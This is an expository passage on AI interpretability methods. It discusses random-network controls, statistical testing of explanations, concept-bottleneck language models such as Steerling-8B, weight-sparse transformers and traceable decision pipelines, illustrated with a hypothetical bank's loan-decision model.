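One reply is to restrict the map to linear formulas, like the weighted sum. In the 410-million-weight Pythia model, an eight-layer flexible map was almost perfect throughout training. A linear map improved roughly in step with the model's own ability to do the task, as it should if it reflects what the model computes. But the restriction assumes that models store information linearly, and there is evidence that they sometimes don't. Linear maps also occasionally scored higher than the model, so they too may perform part of the task. Sutter and colleagues lean toward the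 linear map in this case but admit that they can't give a formal reason.

A more convincing reply is to require that the map work on cases unlike its training cases. When the researchers trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with others, its accuracy was low, apparently because it had memorized something about the names. An ordinary split between training and test data didn't reveal this, because the same names appeared in both. An auditor of the bank's model would have to hold back applications that differ in a way that matters, such as all those in a certain income range, and not just a random tenth.

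We could also accept that several descriptions are valid. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations assume different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. If every surviving explanation of a loan refusal implies that the applicant would have got the loan with debts of €13,600, she can act on that without knowing which explanation is true.

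This works only for questions on which the accounts agree. The adder and the table program give the same answer for every pair of numbers up to 99, but different answers for 130 + 20. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends that researchers report every account that fits, as in "A or B would have been enough", rather than pick one arbitrarily. If at least one account fits exactly, further tests can only shorten the list. Even a researcher who believes that the network runs one true algorithm needs those tests to tell which one it is.

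### What methods find in random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, testing 1,000 regions with no real response would produce about 50 false positives.

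*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly proposes checking methods that look inside a model by running them on a network with random weights, as researchers had already done with pixel maps. The paper cites Heap and colleagues (2025), who found apparently interpretable autoencoder features in transformers with random weights, so a readable label does not prove that training produced the feature.

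In one of the paper's own experiments on probes, the researchers trained probes on the activations of BERT, an early Google language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They did the same with 100 copies of BERT that had random weights. The probes on the trained model did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from the probes on the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies.

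Probes do well on random networks because much of the information is already in the words. "Superb" and "dull" start out as different vectors, random layers scramble them without making them the same, and a probe can learn which pattern goes with which label. In an experiment on place names with a small Pythia model, a probe could predict latitude and longitude before the first layer with an R² of about 0.45, where 1 is perfect. Layers with random weights lowered this to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The difference between trained and random layers is the part of the probe's performance that can be attributed to the model's computation, and it is much smaller than the difference between trained layers and guessing.

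Features in trained models can still be meaningful. But even in a random network, a "debt" feature may respond quite reliably to the word "debt". That response shows what is in the text, while a trace has to show what the model does with it.

### Stating a claim so that it can fail

The simplest remedy is to turn the random networks into a formal comparison. If researchers apply a method to the real model and to B control versions, they can calculate

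p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 random networks matches the real one, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If seven do, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is weak evidence. Twenty random networks are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them matches, and the test doesn't require retraining the model.

A control with random weights rules out only one alternative explanation. Shuffling the labels tests whether the method would find a pattern even when the labels are meaningless. Randomizing a single block of layers tests whether the result depends on that block. Because each control tests something different, researchers should say which they used.

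*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends that researchers report how uncertain a score is. Suppose swapping an internal value for debts changes the bank's decision as predicted in 85% of cases. If that result comes from 17 out of 20 pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 95%. With 170 out of 200, the range narrows to between 79% and 89%. Researchers also often look at results as they come in and decide when to stop. Asiaee's proposal aims for estimates that remain valid whenever they stop.

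More statistical precision doesn't help if the claim being tested is poorly chosen. A very precise estimate of how well a probe reads the postcode doesn't show whether the model uses the postcode, and a narrow range around a circuit's score doesn't rule out a similar circuit. The paper acknowledges that its framework reveals rival explanations but doesn't eliminate them.

Eftekharizadeh's rules are meant to stop researchers from searching until something looks good. He fixes the method, the control and the decision rule in advance, and evaluates each method once on held-out data. He also forbids choosing the layer by how well the intervention works there. In the acronym study, Ameisen and colleagues did choose the range of layers for each group of features by where suppression reduced the logit most. That is reasonable for finding out where a feature acts, but it makes the size of the effect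 weaker evidence that the graph is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise exempts exploratory work from its standards, as long as nobody presents the result as a test.

A bank that followed these rules might state, before the experiment, that a particular direction in layer 20 encodes an applicant's debt-to-income ratio. It would predict that copying the value along this direction from applicants with a ratio of 30% to applicants with a ratio of 50% changes at least 80% of refusals to approvals, when tested on applications not used to find the direction. It would also predict that the same procedure, using a direction fitted to scrambled ratios, changes fewer than 10%.

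If the scrambled direction reversed 60% of the refusals, the bank would have to withdraw the claim. By Eftekharizadeh's standard, it could then describe the causal role of the ratio at that point in the model as "not established". It still couldn't conclude that the model ignores debts, because another layer or an untested combination of neurons might represent them.

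## Systems built so that their decisions can be traced

Several accounts of how a finished model works can pass every test, partly because nobody decided beforehand what the model's steps should be. Some developers therefore try to build systems whose steps people can read from the start.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for this approach in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). By a black box she means a model that people can't follow, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. Her argument has three main premises:

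1. A separate explanation of a black box is sometimes wrong about it.
2. When a decision can cost someone a loan or their freedom, such errors do serious harm.
3. For many of these decisions, an interpretable model would be about as accurate.

If all three hold, there is little reason to use the black box.

Rudin supports the first premise by pointing out that an explanation that matched the black box in every case would be an equivalent model, so people could use it instead. A simpler explanation must differ from the black box in some cases. If it agrees in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a person reading the explanation of her own case can't tell whether it is one of the wrong ones.

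For the third premise, she cites a short list of rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. On records from Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a secret commercial tool that uses far more information. She also expects such rules more generally because many models often fit the same data about equally well, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that one is simple.

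*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* instead argues that if equally good models work in different ways, even a faithful explanation describes only the model that a particular training run happened to produce.

The first two premises mostly carry over to language models. An incomplete explanation need not be false if it is presented as incomplete, but one that gave the wrong cause would still harm an applicant. The third premise is harder to apply. Rudin's best evidence comes from tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of offenses. A language model's inputs are tokens, and a rule like "refuse if the letter contains 'overdue'" would refuse an applicant who wrote "I have never had an overdue bill".

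A bank that bases its decisions on income, debts and missed payments should follow Rudin's advice and use the decision tree. But if the bank also wants to consider a cover letter, it first has to turn the text into facts, and nobody has a short list of rules that can do this well.

### Sending predictions through named concepts

A concept bottleneck is a layer in which each number is a score for a concept that people named before training. Koh and colleagues introduced it in 2020 for models that sort inputs into categories. Their model first scores an input on each concept, then computes its answer from those scores alone. Training penalizes both wrong scores and wrong answers.

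In a language model, the bottleneck comes after the last layer. It reads the hidden state, which is the vector that would normally go to the final matrix, and gives each concept a score between 0 and 1. Each concept also has a vector of its own. The bottleneck multiplies these vectors by their scores and adds them up, and the final matrix turns the sum into logits. The logit for a word y is therefore

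z(y) = Σ s(i) · w(i, y) + r(y), summed over all concepts i

Here s(i) is the score of concept i, w(i, y) is how strongly that concept's vector favors the word y, and r(y) is a remainder that the concepts don't account for. In a strict bottleneck, the remainder is zero.

Suppose the bank's model has three concepts and is choosing the first word of its letter:

| Part | Score | Contribution to "Unfortunately" | Contribution to "We" | Difference |
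|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debts | 0.8 | 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.6 | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Steady job | 0.6 | 0.6 × −0.5 = −0.3 | 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 | −1.2 |
| Informal style | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Remainder | | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Logit | | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

If these are the only two words available, a difference of 0.4 gives "Unfortunately" a probability of about 0.60. Setting only the score for high debts to zero would change the difference to −0.6 and lower the probability to 0.35. We can work this out without running the model because everything after the scores is addition. In an ordinary transformer the logit is also a sum, but its terms come from unnamed heads and MLPs.

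Together, the three concepts favor "We" by 0.1. The unexplained remainder reverses this, although it supplies only 0.6 of the 2.2 logit for "Unfortunately", so even a small unexplained part can settle a close decision.

The table also doesn't explain why the applicant scored 0.8 for high debts. That score depends on all the layers below the bottleneck, which are as hard to interpret as those in any other transformer. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) extends the trace back to the input, using integrated gradients to score how much each word contributed to a concept. The baseline is a "mask" token, a blank that the model learned to fill in during training.

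This partly answers the objection that deleting words creates texts unlike any in the model's training data. But the method also averages over mixtures of the mask and the real word, which did not occur in training.

### Scores that carry more than their names

Leakage occurs when a concept's score reflects information other than what its name describes. Suppose two applicants each owe half their yearly income. The bank's model scores the first at 0.7 for high debts and the second at 0.9, because the second lives in a postcode where the bank used to refuse most people. With a weight of 2.0, the concept adds 1.4 to the first applicant's logit for "Unfortunately" and 1.8 to the second's.

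Both sums are exact, and lowering either score would have the predicted effect. But the second applicant's trace attributes all 1.8 to her debts, when 0.4 of it came from her address.

Training encourages this because a model that learns from past decisions can predict them better if it uses the postcode. If no concept is named "postcode", the model can encode that information in another concept's score, which can take any value between 0 and 1. The label "high debts" is correct for both applicants, so the penalty for wrong concept scores only weakly discourages the difference between 0.7 and 0.9.

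*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. It distinguishes causal faithfulness, which the concept's score can still have, from semantic faithfulness, which the score lacks. This distinction helps an engineer, who can rely on the score when she edits the model. But an applicant reads only the concept's name, so for her the trace is unfaithful, like the one with the mislabeled debts column.

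Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would leave less room for leakage, but a model with thousands of concepts could still encode a postcode by switching on a particular set of irrelevant ones. A stricter option, from Koh and colleagues, is to train the concept scores separately and train the rest of the model on the correct concept labels. Training then doesn't adjust the scores to improve the final prediction, but the rest of the model can use only the information in the labels.

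An auditor who suspects that the postcode is influencing the score for high debts can look for this leakage by changing the postcode in an application and checking whether the score changes.

### Steerling-8B

The largest attempt to apply this idea to language is a model with 8 billion weights that the company Guide Labs released in February 2026. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) claims that the model can trace any token to the prompt, to concepts that people understand, and to training data. The trace to training data is a search for similar passages. The company's later paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, states that this search does not establish which passages influenced the output.

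Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which fills in blanks instead of always adding the next token. It starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills them one at a time, each time choosing the blank it is most confident about. Each position can draw on all the others in its block and on earlier blocks, but not on later ones.

The training text contained 1.35 trillion tokens, mostly from the web, with some academic writing, mathematics and code. To label it, Guide Labs had a language model tag 44 million short passages, then grouped the tags into more than 33,000 named concepts. A smaller model used these concepts to label about 11 billion passages. In a pilot study, people who saw only a concept's characteristic words rated how well various names fit those words. The automatically generated names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names suggested by other people.

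That is good evidence that people can understand the names, but it doesn't test how the model uses the concepts. Most of the labels also cover whole passages, often about 150 tokens long, without marking which words express the concept. Training counts a concept as detected if the model finds it anywhere in the passage, which makes the concept's score at a single word less certain.

The model also has about 100,000 unnamed concepts, which it learned by itself, and a remainder. After a second stage of training, it uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts per token. A trace of the bank's 300-token letter could therefore have up to 48,000 terms, plus a remainder for each token.

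### What the concepts in Steerling-8B account for

Guide Labs measures how much of a logit comes from the concepts as

share = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |remainder|)

where each term is the total contribution of that part, ignoring its sign. The February release put the share at over 84%. The later paper gives 85.1% after the main stage of training, 87.6% after the second stage, and 89.3% after the model learned to follow instructions.

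All these figures combine named and unnamed concepts. Named concepts could contribute nearly all of an 89.3% share or very little of it, and they are the only ones an applicant can read. A high share also doesn't show what decided a close case. In the bank example, by the same formula, the concepts account for 73% of the logit for "Unfortunately" and 94% of the logit for "We", yet the remainder determined which logit was larger.

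Guide Labs defines the remainder as the hidden state minus the contributions of the named and unnamed concepts. Adding all three together gives the original hidden state, so the final matrix receives the same input as it would without a concept layer. This would be true even if the concept scores were random, because the remainder would change to make up the difference. Changing a score affects the output only if the remainder is held fixed.

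A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts don't cause its decisions. The exact sum doesn't rule this out, but removing the remainder provides better evidence. During training, Guide Labs randomly blanked out part of the remainder, which pushed the model to rely more on the concepts. The company reports that dropping the remainder from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks.

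Leaving the remainder out from the start reduced accuracy more. In an experiment with a smaller model, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, leveled off at around 31% without a remainder and 36% with one. Guide Labs therefore kept it, although the design Ismail and colleagues described in December 2025 had none. Even without a remainder, a model could send most of its information through the unnamed concepts.

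### What the concept layer costs, and an outside test

On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%. Meta's Llama 2 7B averaged 48.2%, Llama 3 8B 60.0% and the open model OLMo 2 7B 67.3%. Training the other models in the comparison took 2 to 16 times as much computing power as training Steerling-8B. After instruction training, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks, and the instruction-trained Llama 3 8B averaged 55.4%.

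These comparisons don't separate any performance lost to the concept layer from the effect of less training. To separate the two, Guide Labs trained pairs of smaller models, one with the layer and one without. Both versions improved at similar rates as training increased, so Ismail and colleagues call interpretability a "fixed tax". The layer makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million weights but about 4% of Steerling-8B.

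This is encouraging, but a forecast based on the smaller models predicted a loss (average prediction error) of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, slightly better than the actual 2.72. Assuming that the disadvantage would stay small in a much larger model requires further extrapolation.

All these figures come from Guide Labs. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) redraws the model's architecture and calls it the largest interpretable-by-design language model available to the public, but neither the redrawing nor that description tests what the concepts do.

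In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether editing the concepts could correct mistakes. They gave the model 400 short descriptions of patients, 144 of whom faced a medical hazard. In the cases written by a physician, the model detected 47 of the 132 hazards and missed 85. For each case, they then changed the scores of 20 concepts that had scored differently for detected and missed hazards.

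Of the main settings, switching these concepts off worked best. It corrected 17 of the 85 misses but undid 25 of the 47 correct detections. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 misses and undid 29 correct detections, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

The result is evidence against assuming that a readable concept is automatically a useful control. It is weaker evidence about the accuracy of the traces, because the model was poor at the task even before any editing. It flagged 35% of the hazardous cases and 30% of the harmless ones, so the concepts may have carried little sound judgment. The researchers also chose concepts by their activity rather than their names.

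Guide Labs had also found that steering failed for roughly a third of the concepts it tested in a version of the model from late in the main stage of training. These concepts, mostly less common ones, never became active at any steering strength. The company then trained the model specifically to respond to steering, which improved its results on the steering benchmark.

### Removing most of the connections

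Another way to make a model easier to trace is to limit how its parts connect, without naming its concepts. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to every number in the residual stream. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes models in which most weights are zero. After each training update, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

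One of these models learned to close a piece of quoted text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Its circuit for this is short enough to describe in three steps:

1. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double.
2. An attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the last position.
3. The model outputs the matching mark.

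Across a set of such tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. Without this matching, the circuits might have been smaller just because the model was worse and did less. When the researchers removed only the parts in a circuit, performance on the task fell severely, whereas in GPT-2 small, backup parts had largely made up for such a removal.

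The tasks are simple, though, and nobody has extracted a comparably short circuit for a loan decision. The parts are also unlabeled, so people still have to infer what each one means and test that interpretation. Sparsity mainly supports the premise that a decision can be broken into a manageable number of nodes.

Setting more of a model's weights to zero also makes it worse at predicting text if its size stays the same. A larger model can make up for this, but Gao and colleagues estimated that their models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability. They had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

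Later work has studied small models more closely instead of building much larger ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights in the sparse model for computer code and in a small model that writes simple stories. A substantial fraction of the remaining weights could be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. But a weight can belong to several circuits and contribute differently to each, so an explanation of what it does in one text may not hold in another.

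Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing ordinary one. They trained the two together with "bridges", which convert one model's activations into the other's. A computation can then pass through some layers of each model and still predict text well. This could avoid the extra computation of using a sparse model for everyday work. But the sparse model is a stand-in, like the replacement model behind an attribution graph, so researchers have to test whether the original follows the same steps.

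### Recording every hand-over

A developer can also leave the language model as it is and divide the task around it. Each node in the resulting pipeline is either a call to a language model or a piece of ordinary code, and the software records everything that passes from one node to the next. A bank could set this up as follows:

| Node | What it receives | What it does | What the software records |
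|---|---|---|---|
| Model call 1 | The application | Extracts income and debts | €34,000 and €17,000 |
| Code | The two amounts | Divides debts by income | 50% |
| Model call 2 | The cover letter | Judges whether the job is steady | "Not steady" |
| Code | The ratio and the judgment | Refuses if the ratio is over 40% or the job is not steady | "Refuse" |
| Model call 3 | The decision and its grounds | Writes the letter | The finished letter |

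Anyone with access to the record can see exactly what each node in the pipeline received and returned, and can change a recorded value and rerun the later nodes. If the applicant's debts had been €13,000, the code would have calculated 38% and still refused her because of the second judgment. Finding two sufficient causes like this in a language model can take many experiments, but here both appear in the rule.

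The record doesn't show what happens inside each call. It shows that the second call returned "Not steady", but not whether this was because the applicant had changed jobs three times or because she wrote informally. If the bank repeated the call ten times, it might get "Steady" in four of them. Asking the model for its reasons would add text to the record, but that text could be unfaithful in the same ways as self-explanations and chains of thought.

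How much this matters depends on the node. An employee can check the amounts from the first call against the application, whatever happened inside the model. She can't check "Not steady", because the bank has not defined what counts as steady. The bank could instead ask the model for the start date of each job and let the code apply a written rule. The final decision would then come from something close to the kind of model Rudin recommends, and the language model would only supply facts that people can verify.

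What each node receives also matters. Nguyen (2025) proposes putting a traceable rationale before every answer in *Transforming the black-box decision-making of AI models into explain-then-answer processes*. If the model call that produces the answer can also read the whole application, the answer may not depend on the rationale. If the call receives only the rationale, nothing else about the applicant can affect the answer.

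That restriction resembles a concept bottleneck made of text, and it can leak information in the same way. In its rationale, the model might describe one applicant as "a bit behind on bills" and another, with the same debts, as "a persistent late payer". If it chose the harsher words because of a postcode, the postcode could influence the answer without appearing in the record. A form with fixed fields leaves less room for this than free text does.

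But a form also loses information. If the form had no field for savings, the applicant with €50,000 in savings would be refused, although a model that read her whole file might have noticed them. Adding the field would fix that omission, but the bank would have to know in advance that savings mattered. Mistakes can also accumulate. If a decision depends on three calls that are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right in about 86% of cases.
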